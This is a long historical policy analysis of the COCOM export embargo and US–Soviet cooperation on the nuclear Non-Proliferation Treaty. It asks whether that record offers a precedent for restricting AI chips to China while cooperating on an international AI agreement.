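# COCOM embargoes and US–Soviet nuclear nonproliferation cooperation: a precedent for AI chips and China?

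## The two arrangements and the question they raise for AI

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was the body through which the United States, most of its European allies and Japan agreed what not to sell to communist countries. It lasted from 1949 to 1994. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was COCOM's chief target and one of the NPT's chief sponsors, so for more than twenty years Washington organised an embargo against Moscow while upholding a treaty with it. That history bears on whether the United States could keep advanced AI chips from China while the two countries jointly uphold an international agreement on AI.

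### The embargo

An export embargo is a ban on selling some or all goods to a particular country. American export controls are usually meant to keep a foreign state, organisation or person from acquiring something, according to Casey's (2023) report to Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Governments also use them to signal disapproval.

Few people dispute that a government should withhold weapons from a military rival. Decisions are harder for dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers as examples. Know-how also counts, so a government can control the method of making a machine as well as the machine itself.

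COCOM's founders completed its framework in secret in November 1949, and the committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It was not based on a treaty. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, there was probably never a written understanding, only a gentlemen's agreement that members would follow the rules they had adopted unanimously. Each government applied those rules through its own law. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which required the consent of all the other members.

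COCOM's first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Canada, West Germany, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan, Greece and Turkey followed in 1953. COCOM had 17 members by the end, and NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists Spain and Australia among them. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

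COCOM targeted the rival bloc of the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies, and China. Its members long disagreed about how much to withhold. At many points American officials wanted a total embargo that would slow the whole Soviet economy, and Casey reports that yearly US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. The European members traded more with the East and preferred to withhold only goods with a clear military purpose, a view that generally prevailed from the mid-1950s. Neither approach required anything of the Soviet Union, which was not a member of COCOM.

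### The treaty

The NPT classes a party as a nuclear-weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and as a non-nuclear-weapon state otherwise. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so by that date. France refused to sign the treaty at the time.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the two classes of state very different duties. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state build or acquire them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to build or acquire them. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

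Non-nuclear-weapon states must also accept safeguards, which in practice consist of accounting and inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them to check, in its words, that "nuclear facilities are not misused and nuclear material not diverted from peaceful uses". The treaty does not require safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states' facilities, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to admit inspectors.

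The NPT's restraints therefore fall mainly on countries other than the two rivals. The superpowers accepted some limits on what they could give away and on what they could export without safeguards, but they kept their arsenals. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion. According to a summary by ISSF, an online forum for security scholarship, they argue that the superpowers worked together against further proliferation partly to share the burden of enforcement.

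COCOM could work over Soviet objections, but the NPT needed Soviet participation for legal as well as political reasons. The treaty names the American, Soviet and British governments as its depositaries, the keepers of its official documents, and it could not enter into force until all three and forty other states had ratified it.

A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also depends on nuclear suppliers, the countries that export reactors, nuclear fuel, and the equipment and know-how for producing fuel. Under Article III, parties may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under safeguards. To apply that rule, the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters formed in 1971, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards.

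India exposed the gaps in May 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. The United States had supplied heavy water for the programme. France, a major exporter, was outside the treaty and the committee, and the trigger list covered goods but not technology. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger responded by approving a secret effort to bring the main exporters together, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces this effort through American files. Casey dates the group to 1974, the year of the initiative. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, a White House staff paper, places its first meeting in London on 23 April 1975 and lists seven participants: the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, France, Japan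 and the Soviet Union.

Six of those seven governments belonged to COCOM, which met every week in Paris to decide what to withhold from the Soviet Union. At the same time, the same six were meeting Soviet officials in London to agree on what all seven should withhold from other countries.

### The two side by side

| Year | COCOM | Nuclear nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Founders complete the framework in November; the first embargo list has about 86 items | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
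| 1968 | Embargo in operation, with roughly 160 items | The NPT opens for signature on 1 July in Washington, London and Moscow |
| 1970 | Embargo in operation, with roughly 155 items | The NPT enters into force on 5 March |
| 1975 | Embargo in operation, with roughly 150 items | Seven suppliers, the Soviet Union among them, first meet in London |
| 1980 | Members tighten the embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | The NPT remains in force; the suppliers have not met as a group since 1978 |
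| 1994 | COCOM ceases to exist on 31 March | The NPT remains in force; a year later its parties extend it indefinitely |

COCOM never published its list, so the item counts are estimates, rounded from those in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. They measure the length of the list, not the value of what it blocked. Even so, they rule out the explanation that the two policies could coexist because the embargo had lapsed by the time the cooperation began. The list shrank by almost half from its Korean War peak of 285 items, then held steady while Washington and Moscow brought the NPT into force and organised the nuclear suppliers.

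In January 1980, President Carter halted all licences for high-technology sales to the Soviet Union. The allies followed, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* records that COCOM adopted a policy of no exceptions for Soviet purchases of items under its general embargo. The suppliers' group was dormant by then, but the tighter embargo was not the cause, because the group had stopped meeting two years earlier. The National Security Archive attributes the break in meetings to disagreement among the suppliers, including over full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to inspection and not only the imported item.

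COCOM's end had little to do with nuclear policy either. The Soviet Union, the committee's target, collapsed in 1991. Many allies came to see COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and in November 1993 its 17 members agreed to close it.

### The question for AI

The question is whether the United States and its allies could keep denying China advanced AI chips, and the equipment that makes them, while China acts as co-guarantor of an international AI agreement. A co-guarantor is a great power that helps write an agreement, accepts its limits and helps enforce it on other states. The Soviet Union played this role on nuclear weapons. It helped draft the NPT and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977 it also told Washington about a nuclear test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari Desert, as the nonproliferation scholars William Potter and Sarah Bidgood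 recount in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks).

The COCOM embargo closely resembles today's controls on AI chips. Computers were among the most frequent entries on COCOM's embargo list in the 1970s, and members added semiconductor manufacturing equipment in the 1980s. In 1979 China was under the same COCOM controls as the Soviet Union, although by 1985 members had agreed to process exceptions for China more quickly. When Casey wrote in 2023, the United States was again working with other governments to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China.

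The analogy fits less well on the treaty side. The NPT regulates nuclear material and the equipment for producing it, and the Soviet Union already had the bomb and ample uranium. COCOM kept an atomic energy list, so the two policies overlapped somewhat, but most of the disputed items were industrial goods that the NPT did not cover. An AI agreement might not be separate from export controls in this way. If it relied on counting chips or inspecting the data centres that house them, it would regulate the same item that Washington was withholding from China, its co-guarantor.

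### Three claims

Someone who cites the Cold War as a precedent could mean that the embargo and the nuclear cooperation existed at the same time, that neither seriously damaged the other, or that the same would hold for AI. Proving the first claim can easily be mistaken for proving all three.

The NPT and COCOM were in force at the same time for 24 years, more than 21 of them before the Soviet collapse.

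The survival of both arrangements does not show that neither damaged the other. A treaty can outlast an embargo and still be weaker because of it, if one side shares less intelligence or puts less pressure on its clients than it otherwise would have. The habit of cooperation could also loosen the embargo. Potter and Bidgood, who worked from declassified cables and records of conversations, judge that the cooperation was "largely immune to the political storms swirling around it". Their informed view supports the claim that the arrangements did not damage each other, but it concerns Cold War tensions in general. They do not single out the embargo as a grievance and trace its effects.

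In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, his speech on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter announced a halt to high-technology licences moments after saying that he had asked the Senate to defer consideration of SALT II, a treaty with Moscow to limit strategic nuclear weapons. The invasion caused both decisions, and neither caused the other, so the speech does not show that the embargo undermined cooperation. SALT II was also a different kind of bargain from the NPT, because it limited the superpowers' own arsenals. The episode does show that some forms of US–Soviet cooperation were vulnerable. Testing whether the embargo harmed nonproliferation cooperation requires looking at what Soviet officials did about nonproliferation after the embargo tightened.

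Applying the Cold War record to AI needs a separate argument, even if that record turns out to be entirely reassuring. One reason is trade. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the blocs traded little to begin with, partly because Stalin had kept the Soviet Union and its allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. That isolation made the controls easier to enforce. It probably also made them easier to tolerate, since a country that has never relied on foreign suppliers loses less when they refuse to sell.

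Another reason is that the nuclear partnership has not lasted. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, says that Russia and China have shielded Iran and North Korea from the kind of pressure they once helped apply, and that the 2022 NPT review conference ended without agreement after Russia blocked consensus. The brief argues that all three powers would still gain from working together. If so, a shared interest in restraining third states is not enough to keep rivals cooperating, and the Soviet case must also have depended on other conditions.

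## How COCOM kept technology from the Soviet bloc

COCOM restricted high-technology trade with the Soviet Union but never cut it off entirely. Each member government could veto the others' sales of embargoed goods, though members seldom did so in the 1970s. The embargo's effect on the Soviet Union therefore depended on how the committee handled individual export applications and how much Soviet buyers obtained without its permission.

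### One application

In the mid-1970s, a West German company that wanted to sell a computer to a Soviet factory would first check whether COCOM controlled it. The committee kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list covering nuclear material and reactors, and an industrial list for dual-use items. Members seldom argued about munitions or atomic energy, though they did argue about a West German plan to build a nuclear power station in the Soviet Union. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Some goods on that list, including many computers, were under embargo, and others could be sold to the Soviet bloc in limited quantities. A third group of goods could be sold freely if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

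According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, COCOM members put three kinds of goods on the industrial list. These were goods whose main use was military, goods containing unique know-how that would directly help weapons production, and goods that the Soviet bloc lacked, needed for its weapons and was unlikely to produce for itself within a reasonable time. These criteria followed from NATO's strategy. As the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains, the allies decided in the early 1950s to offset larger Soviet forces with better technology, which committed them to protecting their lead.

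The company would apply to its own government, because COCOM did not deal with firms. Officials in Bonn could refuse, which would end the matter. If they supported the sale, they would ask COCOM in Paris for an exception, describing the computer, the buyer and the intended use. The buyer would also sign a letter promising to use the computer only for the stated civilian purpose. Western governments had little ability to detect a breach and even less to punish one. An American official quoted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* admitted that such letters might have limited effect, but said "it makes us feel good" to receive them.

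The other governments then had 18 days to respond, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly extensions if Bonn wished. The United States often missed the deadline. Five American departments reviewed each request with advice from the CIA and referred disagreements to more senior officials. When Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977, they found that the United States reserved its opinion more often than other members and took longer to reach one. Some American officials did not know that the deadlines existed.

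Any member could block a sale by objecting. Members could also bargain, for example by agreeing to a less powerful model or by restricting who could use it. Many members suspected one another of using the veto to hold back commercial rivals. The National Academies looked for evidence that the United States did this and found none.

Even with unanimous approval from COCOM, the company could still need a re-export licence from the US government if the computer contained American parts. The United States claimed authority over American technology even after it had left the country. West German officials complained that these licences were unpredictable and sometimes depended on how the Soviet Union was treating its dissidents.

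A COCOM refusal was not legally binding either. West Germany could declare the sale to be in its national interest and go ahead, but members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept difficult cases out of the committee and settled them privately with their allies.

### An embargo without a treaty

Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, argues that COCOM had no written agreement because some in NATO doubted that a peacetime embargo was legal. Secrecy also shielded governments from critics at home. In 1979 West German officials expected COCOM to collapse if anyone tried to formalize it, because parliaments would then have to debate the embargo and France would not acknowledge it publicly.

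Without a treaty, COCOM could not punish members, and it had no inspectors. Each government policed its own companies, with uneven results. According to the National Academies, American firms that were unsure whether a product needed permission tended to ask for it or turn down the order. Foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods, especially where governments spent little on enforcement.

The Battle Act of 1951 gave Washington another means of pressure by threatening to end American aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. In 1949 that aid had been worth more than three times Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat had lost much of its force. The United States never carried out the threat. Presidents could let aid continue by certifying that a cut would harm American security, and a COCOM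 exception gave them grounds to do so.

Goods could also reach the Soviet Union through another Western country. To prevent this, members used import certificates, which alerted the buyer's government to the shipment and recorded its confirmation that the buyer would not re-export the goods without its approval. But COCOM members asked for these certificates from only a handful of countries outside the committee, and the National Academies judged that the system was weakest at monitoring exports to non-members. The United States tried to address the same gap by requiring licences for re-exports, but foreign companies often ignored the requirement. Britain, France and Canada passed laws to protect their sovereignty against such American claims of authority.

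According to Raanan, COCOM survived largely because it was informal, so members did not feel that it threatened their independence.

### From the Korean War to détente

After the Korean War ended in 1953, members cut the list from 265 items in March 1954 to 170 that August, and to 118 by July 1958. European governments had pressed for the cuts, and the United States generally gave way to keep the alliance together. In the 1960s members agreed to American proposals to control computers and integrated circuits. In return, the United States dropped many items that the Soviet Union already had.

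In 1962 the United States went further than its allies wished, trying to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by stopping sales of large-diameter pipe. American officials knew that Britain would veto the plan in COCOM, so they took it to NATO. West German companies cancelled their contracts under pressure, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded its own pipe production in the meantime.

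During the détente of the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow tried to ease tensions, members kept the list but made many more exceptions to it. They approved the export of major car and semiconductor factories, and American companies sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools and computers. The figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* cover exception requests for all communist destinations:

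| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Members refused fewer than 2 per cent of the requests over the four years. The United States made about two-fifths of them, largely because of computers, which accounted for more than half the value of approved exceptions in each of these years. American companies were often the preferred or only supplier of computers. But the United States was also the strictest member, objecting to 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977.

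The approval rate makes COCOM look more permissive than it was. Governments did not forward requests that they opposed, and some companies presumably never applied. The rate also counts requests without regard to their value. In 1976 members approved sales worth $162 million, only a little over a third of the value requested that year, while exporters withdrew requests worth $187 million.

Approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. Raanan puts the total for 1971–75 at $590 million, still less than 1 per cent of COCOM members' exports to the embargoed countries. But a small sale could matter militarily. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives the example of the American company Bryant Grinder, which the Nixon administration allowed to sell precision machines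 for making ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

COCOM approved more exceptions in 1975, the year the nuclear suppliers first met, than in any other year in the table. So when Moscow began coordinating nuclear exports with the West, the embargo it faced allowed a fair amount of legal trade through exceptions.

### From products to know-how

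Some American officials thought that COCOM was controlling the wrong things. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a Defense Science Board study known as the Bucy Report, covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Its task force of officials and industry executives, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, concluded that the knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product mattered far more than the product itself. A country that learns to make computers can produce more of them and improve on them, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back.

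The task force worried most about sales that included teaching, such as a "turnkey" factory, which a foreign supplier builds and hands over ready to run. It also wanted tight control of "keystone" equipment, the specialised machines that complete an otherwise ordinary production line. Most product sales passed on little current know-how, so governments could lift controls on those without direct military importance. The report also rejected promises about end use as a safeguard for know-how, because a factory that had learned a technique could apply it to weapons.

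Congress adopted the task force's approach of focusing controls on know-how in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The task force had hoped to remove many products from control, but Lind and Mastanduno argue that its approach widened the embargo, because the same know-how often serves both civilian and military production. European governments objected that they had no legal power to control know-how and that nobody could separate it from the product. COCOM's members later combined controls on know-how with controls on products. In the early 1980s they added controls on robotics, some software and equipment for making semiconductors, and ended a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

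### After Afghanistan

The no-exceptions policy of 1980 barred exceptions for the Soviet Union, but not for Eastern Europe. It applied only to the general embargo, COCOM's strictest grade of control, so members could still approve sales of less advanced goods to the Soviet Union, in some cases without consulting anyone.

President Reagan persuaded the allies to hold a ministerial meeting of COCOM in January 1982, the first in 25 years. They agreed to review the industrial list and to make their national controls equally effective. They later created a group of military experts to advise on which technologies would help Soviet forces.

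The allies would not follow Washington beyond military technology. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, the United States banned sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and extended the ban to foreign companies. The ban threatened a gas pipeline that Western Europe was building with Moscow. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the sanctions before the end of 1982.

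### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

COCOM's best-known failure began at about the same time. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, wanted machines that could cut very smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter and so harder to track. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had turned down earlier Soviet approaches. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment.

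King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how two companies evaded COCOM's ban on selling machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement to the Soviet bloc. In 1981 Toshiba Machine supplied the Soviet Union with four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a permitted two-axis model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for simpler machinery. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the companies altered the machines to a lower standard for export and that Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold another four advanced machines, disguised as drilling equipment.

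Other COCOM members had no chance to veto these sales. The false descriptions made the machines appear to fall below the embargo threshold, so national officials licensed them without asking COCOM in Paris for an exception, which would have required unanimous approval.

In one account of how the sale was discovered, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. Individual governments imposed the penalties. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The US Congress then barred both companies from the US market for three years, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Japan also enforced its export controls more strictly, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs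 sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* describes.

The military damage is much harder to establish. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be useful. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's claim that a French firm may have sold the Soviet Union such machines first, and American officials' reply that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's sale. Norwegian police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of the equipment ended up in military plants. If the police were right, the Toshiba machines were a small part of a large trade, and it is hard to credit them alone with the change in Soviet submarines.

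Other breaches drew less attention. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry cite a semiconductor smuggling operation in 1977–80 and the diversion of VAX computers in 1983, both of which helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. They consider Toshiba–Kongsberg the only evasion that provoked a strong American response, and attribute that response partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition.

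### How far the embargo held the Soviet Union back

Theft was an important source of Western technology for the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire it. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Lind and Mastanduno rightly cite the figure as evidence that COCOM leaked, but it does not show how much technology the Soviet Union wanted and failed to get, or how much having to steal technology, rather than buy it openly, delayed its programmes.

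Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and sat on Bucy's task force, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to between four and six years a decade later. The figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, even allowing for differences in what each measured. Both came from a department that favoured strict controls, and neither separates the embargo's effect from the many other causes of the lead.

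Pentagon studies cited in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* estimated that free access to the embargoed technology would save the Soviet military between $500 million and $1 billion a year. They estimated that the United States would then have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up, far more than the Soviet Union would save.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held the country back more than COCOM did. Installing unfamiliar equipment put Soviet managers' production quotas at risk. Engineers often copied Western products, but by the time they had reproduced a design and built a factory for it, Western companies had moved on to newer designs. The state also allocated the technology it acquired wastefully. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency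 and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be pursuing the same IBM computer.

The embargo itself may have made technology harder to absorb, because a stolen machine comes without the training and continuing help that the Bucy task force considered the most effective means of transfer. But Soviet experience with legal imports suggests that this was only part of the problem. Philip Hanson, who studied the Soviet chemical industry, found that it remained dependent on Western suppliers even after importing a lot of their equipment. At one plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

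Others give the embargo more credit. Ramon Marks, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, says that export controls played "a critical role" in the West's Cold War success. He points to how backward Russian society looked to visitors after 1989, but central planning could also explain that. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that COCOM worked, despite the leaks they document. In the 1980s, the National Academies called COCOM "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument of control".

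Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The Soviet Union remained a formidable military rival for four decades despite COCOM. But for most of that time, COCOM's members had the more modest aim of preserving their lead in military technology, and the embargo plausibly helped them do that. Hanson judged that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed their development. The evidence supports that cautious judgment better than it supports any specific estimate of the delay in years. It also suggests that Moscow had a real grievance over the embargo, which it could partly evade, while it was working with Washington against the spread of nuclear weapons.

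## How Washington and Moscow came to sponsor the NPT together

While COCOM was withholding computers and machine tools from Soviet factories, the Soviet Union's main concern in nuclear diplomacy was making sure that West Germany never got nuclear weapons. American leaders also wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but they had promised to defend West Germany and could not risk alienating it. The two governments spent much of the 1960s looking for a treaty that would meet both their needs.

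### Berlin and the Irish resolution

Ireland proposed the treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning for one at the United Nations in 1958, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them or share the information needed to make them. Other countries would promise not to make or acquire them. The resolution did not touch existing arsenals, and Watkins, in *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, describes it as guaranteeing the two superpowers' arsenals. It also left "control" undefined, which made it easier for Washington to support because the United States kept nuclear weapons in several NATO countries.

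By then, Soviet anxiety about Germany had contributed to two crises. In 1958 and again in 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in reading these ultimatums as an indirect warning about a nuclear-armed West Germany, which might try to reunify Germany. Dean Rusk, President Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German move towards an independent nuclear force as grounds for war.

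In 1961, Kennedy considered a direct trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons, but he was unwilling to force this on Bonn. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers found a less direct solution in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for signatories without a bomb to develop one. It also came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. To reassure Bonn, Washington agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently.

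### The multilateral force

An American offer to give West Germany a part in a nuclear fleet made a nonproliferation treaty harder to agree. The proposed fleet, called the multilateral force, would have put nuclear missiles on ships with crews from several NATO countries. A council of the participating states would have controlled it, but the United States could have vetoed firing the missiles. Cameron explains the plan as an answer to West German demands for a role in NATO's nuclear operations. Watkins adds that Washington wanted to keep Bonn from forming a nuclear partnership with France. Moscow would not accept German access to nuclear weapons in any form, and according to Watkins, the dispute stalled the treaty for four years.

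Each side published a draft treaty in 1965. The American draft would have allowed the fleet as long as it did not create another country or organisation able to use nuclear weapons independently. The Soviet draft would have banned any sharing of ownership or control of nuclear weapons, including through an alliance. Moscow also had to satisfy its allies. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, had urged Khrushchev in 1963 not to sign any treaty that would still allow the fleet.

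China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had already named China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel, as well as West Germany, as countries that might soon build one. The Chinese test showed that even a poor country could build one. A government committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned President Johnson that if countries such as India and Egypt followed, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back. According to the political scientist Andrew Coe, in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), the committee also recognised that the United States could not stop proliferation without Soviet help.

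Johnson still hesitated to drop the fleet. According to Cameron, both governments compromised only in the second half of 1966, after further evidence that India was moving towards a bomb. Washington let the plan for a multilateral force lapse. In return, Moscow did not insist that Washington renounce it publicly, and accepted a permanent West German seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies would discuss nuclear policy without owning nuclear weapons.

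The wording of Articles I and II reflects this compromise. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and under Article II a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive them. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet. But neither article mentions NATO's existing arrangement, in which allied crews trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. The United States kept control of those weapons in peacetime, and told its allies that it would therefore not be transferring them unless war broke out, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. In late 1966 Moscow stopped asking for an explicit ban on the practice, in exchange for assurance on its main concern, a West Germany with nuclear weapons of its own.

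### Inspections and the identical drafts

The next dispute was over who would inspect West Germany's nuclear industry. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged with France to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which ran its own inspections. The five wanted to keep Euratom's inspections, partly because they feared that outside inspectors would learn their industrial secrets. The Soviet Union objected that West Germany's partners would in effect be inspecting themselves, and wanted the IAEA to carry out the inspections instead.

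On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They had not settled the inspection dispute, so they left Article III blank. The complete drafts of January 1968 required non-nuclear-weapon states to reach safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other States". Those words allowed the Euratom countries to negotiate as a group. These countries kept Euratom's inspections, and the IAEA gained the right to verify the results. Moscow got the international check it wanted but had to accept a role for Euratom.

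West German and Japanese companies also complained that inspections would put them at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that did not have to accept any. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those important to national security. The Soviet Union did not make such an offer until the 1980s. The inspections that other countries had to accept were limited, and *Fighting Proliferation* observes that the treaty's framers in the end opposed intrusive ones.

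### What the other states obtained

Once the superpowers agreed, they still had to persuade the countries that would be forgoing nuclear weapons. Their August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding commitment, and the January 1968 drafts added Article VI, a promise to negotiate in good faith. Gibbons (2021) calls this a "watered down" response to their demands. Cameron cites a similar judgment by Matthew Harries, who points out that Article VI obliges parties to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude any. Harries argues that enough non-nuclear-weapon states accepted the weak wording because they valued the security of a world with fewer nuclear powers.

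The sponsors also wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and other governments would not bind themselves permanently, so the parties agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* describes an indefinite treaty as beyond the two superpowers' combined diplomatic power.

Countries giving up the bomb wanted protection from those that kept it. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states that had none on their territory. Washington rejected it because it would have excluded West Germany, where American weapons were based. In June 1968 the three sponsors, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, made a weaker commitment to seek immediate action from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear-weapon party to the treaty with nuclear weapons.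 The Council welcomed their declarations in Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with France, India and three others abstaining. Since each sponsor could veto Council action, the assurance offered little protection against the sponsors. It was more plausible as a joint promise of help against China, India's main nuclear worry.

Seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate delayed its approval until March 1969. West Germany, a US ally, did not sign until November 1969 or ratify until 1975. Romania, the most independent Soviet ally, had argued in Geneva for stronger disarmament and security commitments before it signed. Cameron writes that many governments in both halves of Europe suspected the superpowers of preserving their dominance at their allies' expense. China and France stayed out for decades, and India, Pakistan, Israel,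 Brazil and South Africa also refused to sign.

### What the sponsors took on

| Article | United States and Soviet Union | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to nobody; do not help non-nuclear-weapon states to make or acquire them | Do not receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them |
| III | Accept no compulsory inspections; export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | Accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities; follow the same export rule |
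| VI | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline for results | The same |
| VIII | May each block any amendment | May block an amendment only while on the IAEA's governing board |
| X | May withdraw at three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests | The same |

The treaty's restrictions on the nuclear powers were narrow. Article I bars a nuclear-weapon state from helping non-nuclear-weapon states build a bomb, but not from helping another nuclear-weapon state, so the United States could continue its nuclear weapons cooperation with Britain. No article limited how many weapons the superpowers built or how far they improved them. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a conference at Notre Dame that listed four aims for the treaty, of which only the ban on transferring weapons restricted the nuclear powers.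 The conference mentioned disarmament separately, as something the treaty should make easier.

The Soviet Union had its own weapons, reactors and uranium, so it could carry out all these duties without importing anything from the West. Article IV encourages trade in peaceful nuclear technology, but Moscow came to the talks as a supplier of that technology. In return, it wanted an end to the multilateral force and reliable limits on West Germany. Washington could agree to both without licensing any sale that COCOM forbade.

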